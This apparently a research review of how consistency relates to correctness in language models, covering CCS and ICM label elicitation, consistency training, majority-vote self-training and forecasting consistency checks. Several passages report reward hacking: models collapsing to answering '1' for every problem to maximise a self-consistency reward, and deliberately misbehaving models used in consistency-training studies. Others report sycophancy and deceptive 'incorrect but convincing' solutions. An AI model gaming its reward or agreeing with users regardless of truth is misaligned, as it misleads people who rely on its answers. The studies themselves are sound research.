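A test that requires every sample to be correct rewards consistent answers only when they are right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 18 recent models. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and within each family the task stays the same while details such as the names or layout change. Each model answered every question six times.

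Kelly and colleagues used these six answers to estimate the chance that four attempts in a row would all be correct. If a model was right five times out of six, the chance is one-third, because 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of its answers avoid the mistake. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family to get the family's score. A model that made one mistake in its 24 answers to a family would have an ordinary accuracy of 96% but a score of only 33%. A model that gave the same wrong answer to one question all six times would be perfectly stable on that question but would score zero for the family.

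| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | Right four times out of four on all four questions in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

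Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail on easy questions in general. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's figure in the last column by more than four points.

On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right. Only the second half would be visible to someone who repeated the question and looked for changes in the answer. (A model that is wrong six times might give six different wrong answers, but the study doesn't report how often this happened.)

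GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was also the most likely to repeat a failure. It failed 2.2% of single tries and would have failed four tries in a row on 2.1% of the questions. So after one failure, the chance that it would also fail the next three tries was over 90%, compared with 50% to 75% for each of the other 17 models. Sampling it repeatedly would therefore correct hardly any of its wrong answers.

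Small changes to the question exposed more failures than repetition did. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly all six times. However, a tester can't find such failures by comparing the four answers, because changing a question may also change its correct answer. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues had worked out the correct answer to each version, so they could tell which one the models got wrong.

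## Labels chosen for their coherence: Internal Coherence Maximization

For some tasks, unlike Kelly and colleagues' puzzles, nobody can reliably work out the right answers. Developers usually teach a pretrained model a task by giving it labelled examples, such as solutions marked correct or incorrect. The model may learn the mistakes of the people who write the labels, and if it is trained on people's ratings of its answers, it may learn to make errors they can't detect. Both problems get worse as models take on work that people struggle to check.

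Several groups have therefore tried to get labels from the model itself by searching for the labels that fit together best. This method relies more on coherence than a vote does, and it has worked better than one would expect from Russell's objection.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's activations without labels. CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the probe converts the activations for each into a probability that the text is true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".

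The most obvious difference between the texts is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.49 + 0.64, or 1.13. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

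A probe that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" for the question about cats also has a loss of 0.01. The loss therefore can't be used to tell a probe that is right about everything from one that is wrong about everything. Burns and colleagues described a way to tell them apart without labels in principle, but in their tests they scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and reported the higher accuracy.

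CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. CCS did especially well when the prompt began with a series of wrong answers. Such prompts lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The model's activations evidently still carried information about the right answers when its outputs had become less reliable.

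### Other features that pass the same test

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this consistent structure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of a question has it. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if the question contains the letter *z*, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

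The theorem shows that such probes exist, but training might still tend to find the one that tracks truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

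In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, which the researchers again chose at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive, though they may only have detected whether the word she used matched the proposed answer. In another test, example answers showed Alice getting every question about companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers as Alice on new questions about companies, though they did well on other topics.

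CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. This suggests that much of CCS's success came from the paired texts.

Farquhar and colleagues expected that further consistency requirements would not solve the main problem. Representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict internet text, and any of those sets of beliefs may be consistent too. This is the alternative systems objection applied to rival systems within a single model.

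### How ICM scores and searches

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to answer this objection with a stronger form of coherence. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model that has learned only to predict text to label each of a set of statements, such as "this solution is correct", True or False.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability. To calculate it, ICM removes one label, shows the model all the other statements with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the label it removed. It repeats this for every statement and adds up the logarithms. If *D* is the labelled set, *x*ᵢ a statement and *y*ᵢ its label, then:

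P(*D*) = Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled statements)

The sum is high when the labels follow one standard that the model can infer from the examples. Random labels have a low sum because the other examples give the model little help in predicting each label.

Giving every statement the same label would also be very predictable, so ICM subtracts a penalty, I(*D*), for contradictions. For mathematics, two different answers to one problem can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is:

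U(*D*) = α × P(*D*) − I(*D*)

The number α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues started with 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

Two thousand statements have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few statements at random, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another statement, often one logically related to those it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model considers most probable given the rest.
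3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U(*D*) has gone up. If U(*D*) has gone down by an amount *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*).

ICM repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to statements it has already labelled. The temperature *T*, which is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling answers, starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Keeping some of these changes early on can help the search escape from a bad start. In one check, the search needed an average of two to four steps per statement.

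### Four statements and their reversal

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check other code, and hacking them means passing them without doing the work. Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. The table shows these four and the labelling that marks every statement true. The original example has no numbers, so the probabilities here are invented, and α is 50.

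| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Penalty for contradictions | Probability of each label given the others | U(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0 | 0.95 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | 0.80 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | 0.50 | −138.6 |
| True, False, False, True | 0 | 0.50 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 4 | 0.99 | −6.0 |

The second row reverses every label in the first and is just as logically consistent. It also follows a single standard, since the worse act is always labelled more harmless. Mutual predictability counts against the two mixed labellings, in which lying is judged by one standard and hacking by the opposite one. But the intended labelling scores higher than its reversal only because the model was trained on a lot of text in which "harmless" has its usual meaning. If people had always used the word to mean "harmful", the same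 algorithm would choose the second row.

With these numbers, the contradictory labelling in the last row has the highest score, because a penalty of 4 is small when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, which is why ICM repairs them at step 3.

### Results with and without true labels

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels and tested them on new examples. They used the 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to GSM8K problems and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two tasks.

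| Source of the labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| True labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| No labels (CCS probe) | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

The Alpaca task is to decide which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. No independent fact settles which reply is better, so the answer key is a majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. When Wen and colleagues asked the untrained Llama models directly, the models were correct about 60% of the time on TruthfulQA and did no better than chance on the other two tasks.

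They also tried a task at which models are much better than people, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five people labelled pairs of posts. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set, where random guessing would give 50%. The consistency rule was very weak, since anyone who picks one post from each pair satisfies it. Llama reached about 80% with ICM's labels, the same as with the true ones.

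Models trained on ICM's labels did considerably better than models trained on equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own concept of a correct label. If so, ICM's errors may follow patterns already in the model, as self-consistent errors do, and a search for coherence would not tend to correct them.

For a larger test, the researchers used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet. From these labels they trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant from Anthropic's human labels. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants equal scores on average. The unsupervised assistant scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code, where the human labels were probably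 of high quality. These scores reflect which replies another reward model rates highly, so they are weaker evidence about truth than the results on GSM8K.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the hidden standard treated that one as better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels that favour the poems about the sun are perfectly consistent, but nothing in pretraining connects mentioning the sun with a poem's quality. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, says that people still have to supply something like a description of the task, because the algorithm gives limited control over what the model learns.

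### How much of the gain needs ICM

In 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with much simpler methods. The simplest was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap in accuracy between asking the model directly and showing it many true labels. For instance, if asking directly gave 60% accuracy and many true labels gave 90%, closing 53% of the gap would give about 76%. Random labels contain no information about the answers, but the examples show the model what kind of task it has.

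Another method used the model's own predictions as examples for the next round of predictions and removed contradictions between rounds. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Wen and colleagues had attributed most of ICM's success to mutual predictability, while Shrivastava and colleagues think the repeated predictions and the consistency rules mattered most. These views overlap, because predicting each label from earlier ones tends to make the labels mutually predictable.

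Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule used information from the answer key, although Wen and colleagues described it as a rule that two different answers can't both be true. It required ICM to give the same label to answers with the same true label, and opposite labels to answers with opposite true labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The key gives all four the same label, so if the model labels London correctly, the rule ensures that the other three are correct too. Some of the 90.9% therefore came from the answer key, though probably not most of it, because Wen and colleagues did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA with no consistency rule at all.

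ICM was also difficult to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples, and nobody without an answer key would know to stop at 75%.

The simpler methods also stopped matching training on true labels when there was more data. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on true labels gained roughly ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that small training runs mainly bring out what a model has already learned, while larger ones teach it something new. They did not test ICM with this much data.

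### Three conditions that ordinary tests leave out

Benchmarks such as GSM8K are unusually favorable to these methods because correctness is the most noticeable difference between the examples, about half the statements are true, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed these conditions one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods. They used repeated prediction in place of ICM because it takes much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

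They began by adding a distracting feature to pairs of GSM8K solutions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered them by less than five, and a change of tense by less than two. Another dataset contained political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When asked which statements were accurate, almost every method gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. This resembles the experiment with Alice, except that the distracting feature was already in the data.

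Next they changed the balance of the training examples. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and in practice nearly all available examples would be safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled examples of an easy task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model. But imbalance did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, which surprised the researchers.

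Finally, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give confident predictions for the mathematics and uncertain ones for the opinions. Some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but their predictions for the opinions were nearly as confident.

Combining several probes, or adding some labelled data from an easier task, helped in some cases but didn't solve any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may be "silent", because people will most want to use these methods where they have no labels to check the results against.

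### Coherence on top of a prior

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that choosing labels for their coherence works because the "supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior". The prior is the set of probabilities a pretrained model gives to possible answers before anyone trains it on the task. The model learned these probabilities from a vast amount of text, much of it written by people who had observed what they were writing about.

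Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the prior gives to all of them together. This probability is the probability of the first answer, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. It gives a probability of 0.30 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and divides the remaining 0.70 equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

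Taken separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35, and mayonnaise on either has 0.30. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a joint probability of 0.30, against 0.175 for mustard and ketchup. The mayonnaise pair is the better choice if both answers must be right, but the mustard and ketchup pair gets more answers right on average, 0.70 compared with 0.60. So even with a perfect prior, the most coherent answers don't always have the highest expected accuracy.

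More probable answers also have shorter descriptions, because a code can use fewer bits for them. Maximizing coherence therefore favours answers that follow a simple pattern, where the prior determines what counts as simple. Qiu and colleagues consider methods that combine accuracy on some labelled examples with a preference for short descriptions. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available.

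Qiu and colleagues point out that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best method in ordinary cases. The theorem also assumes that the method uses some labelled examples. They conjecture that coherence alone can do as well, because the prior already reflects earlier training data.

The theory explains why ICM did well where people's writing contains the relevant standard and failed on the sun poems, where it doesn't. This is close to weak foundationalism, with the prior supplying the initial credibility that Lewis required of his witnesses. But where most of the text is wrong, the prior will support the error, and coherence may strengthen it.

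One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments offers more support for coherence. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and also solutions meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged each one alone. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more, so a measure of this mutual support separated the two kinds much better than individual probabilities did. This preliminary result suggests that coherence across problems can expose falsehoods that a weak judge would miss in any single answer.

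### Making consistency a training goal

CCS and ICM use coherence to find labels, but some researchers want developers to train models for consistency more generally. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many faults don't show in any single answer. For example, a model might tell one user that an argument is strong and tell another, who dislikes it, that it is weak. Each reply may look reasonable, and someone would have to compare them to see that the model is agreeing with whoever asks, a fault known as sycophancy.

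They propose adding a consistency score to the usual training objective:

usual objective + λ × average consistency score

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. A score might be 0 when two related answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't. Pres and colleagues argue that recognising a mismatch is often easier than specifying the right behaviour in advance, so another language model can do the scoring.

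One of their examples shows how consistency can spread an error. A model learns the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" and should then reject whatever contradicts it. The statement is false, because Meiji's son Taishō succeeded him in 1912. A model that applied it consistently would have to deny that Taishō and every later emperor had reigned, whereas a model that only memorised it would make a single mistake.

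Pres and colleagues note that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. They therefore want developers to combine consistency with objectives that reward good answers or with limits on how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. They also deny that models should be perfectly consistent. With these conditions, the proposal is reasonable and close to Hofweber and colleagues' view that coherence matters once truth is already the standard.

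The effect of such training depends on the behaviour it makes consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Most runs reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but all seven methods made sycophancy worse more often than better. In the sycophancy test, a user proposed a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem, and the model failed if it agreed.

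Africa and Mani think consistency training tends to remove faults that come and go and to strengthen stable ones. But the match between the answers may not be the main cause, because further training on the model's own outputs, with no selection for consistency, explained much of the improvement on the unstable faults.

### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest way to train a model for consistency is to reward it when its answers agree with each other. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each training step, they sampled 32 answers from the model to each of 16 mathematics problems. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to that problem and 0 if it didn't, regardless of which answer was correct.

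This worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems was about twice its starting accuracy and matched what it achieved when trained with true answers. On the third, harder set, DAPO, accuracy at first rose just as fast. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training continued longer.

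The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this strategy maximizes the reward, since a model that always answers "1" gives perfectly consistent answers.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reported that outcome. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained in the same way on science questions settled on "0". Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer.

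A model can also fail without giving the same answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question the reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right, so the result depends heavily on starting accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2025 AIME, where nearly all its majority answers were wrong from the start. The model's answers came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

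The model improved early on even though many of the votes were wrong even then. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whole batches of questions. A training step combines the effects of many votes, so errors that push the model in unrelated directions may largely cancel, while a shared error, such as a growing preference for "1", does not. The earlier distinction between scattered and clustered mistakes applies here too, but now each step also changes the model that will cast the next votes.

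ICM in its basic form avoids this loop because the model stays fixed while the algorithm chooses the labels. Shrivastava and colleagues saw collapses on large datasets when they generated new labels from the model as it trained. They could prevent these collapses by choosing all the labels beforehand, but accuracy then suffered in other ways. Qiu and colleagues ran into a similar problem without retraining, when they used a model's latest answers as the examples for its next ones. Drawing half the new answers from the original prompt made the process more stable. Even with this change, their small model's accuracy rose from 25% to an average peak of 46%, then fell to 36% by the end.

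*Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes another remedy, which keeps the same kind of reward but trains only the reasoning tokens, not the final answer. Training therefore can't directly reinforce a number the model often gives, and accuracy stayed close to what training with true answers achieved. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, which would preserve most of the gains. They would choose when to stop by testing the model on a small set of problems, which requires known answers.

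## Forecasts: consistency before the outcome and accuracy after it

Anyone can check immediately whether a forecast is consistent with the same forecaster's other forecasts, but they can score its accuracy only after the event. Researchers can therefore measure how well consistency predicts accuracy.

### Checks that need no outcome

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. It should then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win the tournament otherwise. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and we know this before the first match. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the World Cup to introduce a method for finding mistakes in models that may know more than the people testing them.

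The study tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, most of them from an existing dataset, and on variants of those questions. The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. The paraphrase check requires the same forecast when a question is reworded. The monotonicity check uses quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100 metres world record, which can't get slower. The last check requires the probabilities to satisfy Bayes' theorem, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

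Each check scores violations from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2. For negation, a violation was strong if the probabilities of an event happening and not happening added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
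| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the three simpler checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule. Fixing one kind of inconsistency didn't fix the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its strong paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%.

Even a very capable system can fail such checks. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. In those cases at least one evaluation was badly wrong, although a human tester might not have known the right one.

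### A guaranteed profit

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten checks. One concerns conjunctions. If a model gives two events probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both happen must be between 0.3 and 0.6. Another concerns conditional forecasts. If a model gives a candidate a 0.5 chance of being nominated, and a 0.6 chance of winning the election if nominated, it must give a 0.3 chance that the candidate does both.

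To compare violations of different rules, they used the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain, and has to buy and sell bets at those prices. A bet that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 50 cents. A trader who sells the model both bets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, because exactly one bet wins, so the trader makes 10 cents whether or not it rains.

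Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of forecasts allows a Dutch book if and only if the forecasts are jointly inconsistent with the laws of probability. Checking for Dutch books is therefore a complete test of whether the forecasts in the set are consistent.

Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate market, in which a computer program always quotes a price. A trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *b* receives ln(*b*/*a*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't, and pays when the amount is negative. If the forecasts are 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.5505 and 0.4495. If it rains, the trader loses 8.6 cents on the rain price and gains 9.6 cents on the other. If it stays dry, the trader gains 11.7 cents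 on the rain price and loses 10.6 cents on the other. The profit is about one cent either way, which only just fails the check, because Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure. Errors near 0 or 1 lose the forecaster more money than errors of the same size near the middle.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

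### The Brier score and de Finetti's second result

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) traces to a 1950 paper. The score for one forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

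The table adds the scores for "rain" and "no rain".

| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry | Expected total if the real chance of rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.82 |

The forecasts in the second row score better than those in the first whichever way the event turns out. De Finetti showed that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, there is a consistent set with a better total Brier score in every possible outcome. No other set scores better than a consistent one in every possible outcome.

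If we plot the forecast for rain on one axis and the forecast for no rain on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent forecasts form the straight line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.55, 0.45), is closer to both ends, so it scores better whether or not it rains. With more questions, the line becomes a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, but moving an inconsistent forecast to the nearest point of the shape still brings it closer to every corner.

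This is the best argument that consistency helps accuracy, and it doesn't depend on any facts about the forecaster. But it shows only that *some* consistent set is better. The third row of the table is consistent, but if the real chance of rain is 0.5, its expected score is much worse than the inconsistent pair's. Consistent forecasts can also be uninformative. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that when each question has three possible labels, a system that always gives 1/3 to a label and 2/3 to its negation passes every check but provides no information about the question.

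The guarantee also covers only the total over the related questions. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. This is inconsistent, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 0.45 for both. If the real chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it less accurate. The total squared distance from the real chances still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but someone who cared only about the first question now has a worse forecast.

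### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with Brier scores for a range of forecasters, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used 242 questions from online forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. A positive correlation between the two measures means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

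| Check, measured by guaranteed profit | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better models tend to do everything better, so some correlation between consistency and accuracy was likely anyway. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. The conditional check predicted Brier scores clearly better than the exam did. But the comparison covered few forecasters, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck. The negation check, which is the easiest to run, gave the opposite result on the news questions.

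Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer relationship between consistency and accuracy in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next trading day, such as a return within a certain range. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by consistency still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. The Brier scores probably varied so little because next-day stock returns are hard for anyone to predict. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could affect their accuracy scores.

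The inconsistency was not mostly random. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model of the 15, gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so repeating a question, as self-consistency does, would have revealed hardly any of its contradictions. Adding a user's note that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made the contradictions much worse. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated them.

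These studies compare models, but a user is more likely to want to know which of one model's answers to trust. Potash (2026) tested this in *Latent Coherence* with questions whose correct probabilities he could calculate. One kind of question describes a news source's record and asks how likely its latest report is to be true. In separate conversations, the model estimates how likely the source is to be careful, how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful, and how likely it is to be true if the source is careless. If those estimates are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, the direct answer should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78.

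In all seven models Potash tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer tended to be less accurate the further it was from the calculated one (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Potash notes that this is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is a useful warning, but the user can't tell from it which answer is better. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers were far apart, the direct one was usually worse, whereas for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the calculated one had the larger average error.

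### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. Their program generated questions related to the original one, asked the model about all of them, and replaced its original forecast with the price to which the trader in their market would move it. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. This doesn't conflict with de Finetti's result, which guarantees an improvement across a whole set of related questions, but not on the one question the user asked.

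Yuan and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026. They had GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several others with a known logical relation to it, and GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts after reading the whole group along with GPT-5.1's reasoning. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

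The table shows how this and other methods changed the results on 1,587 test questions. The last column covers sets of alternatives, including negation pairs, whose probabilities should add up to 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
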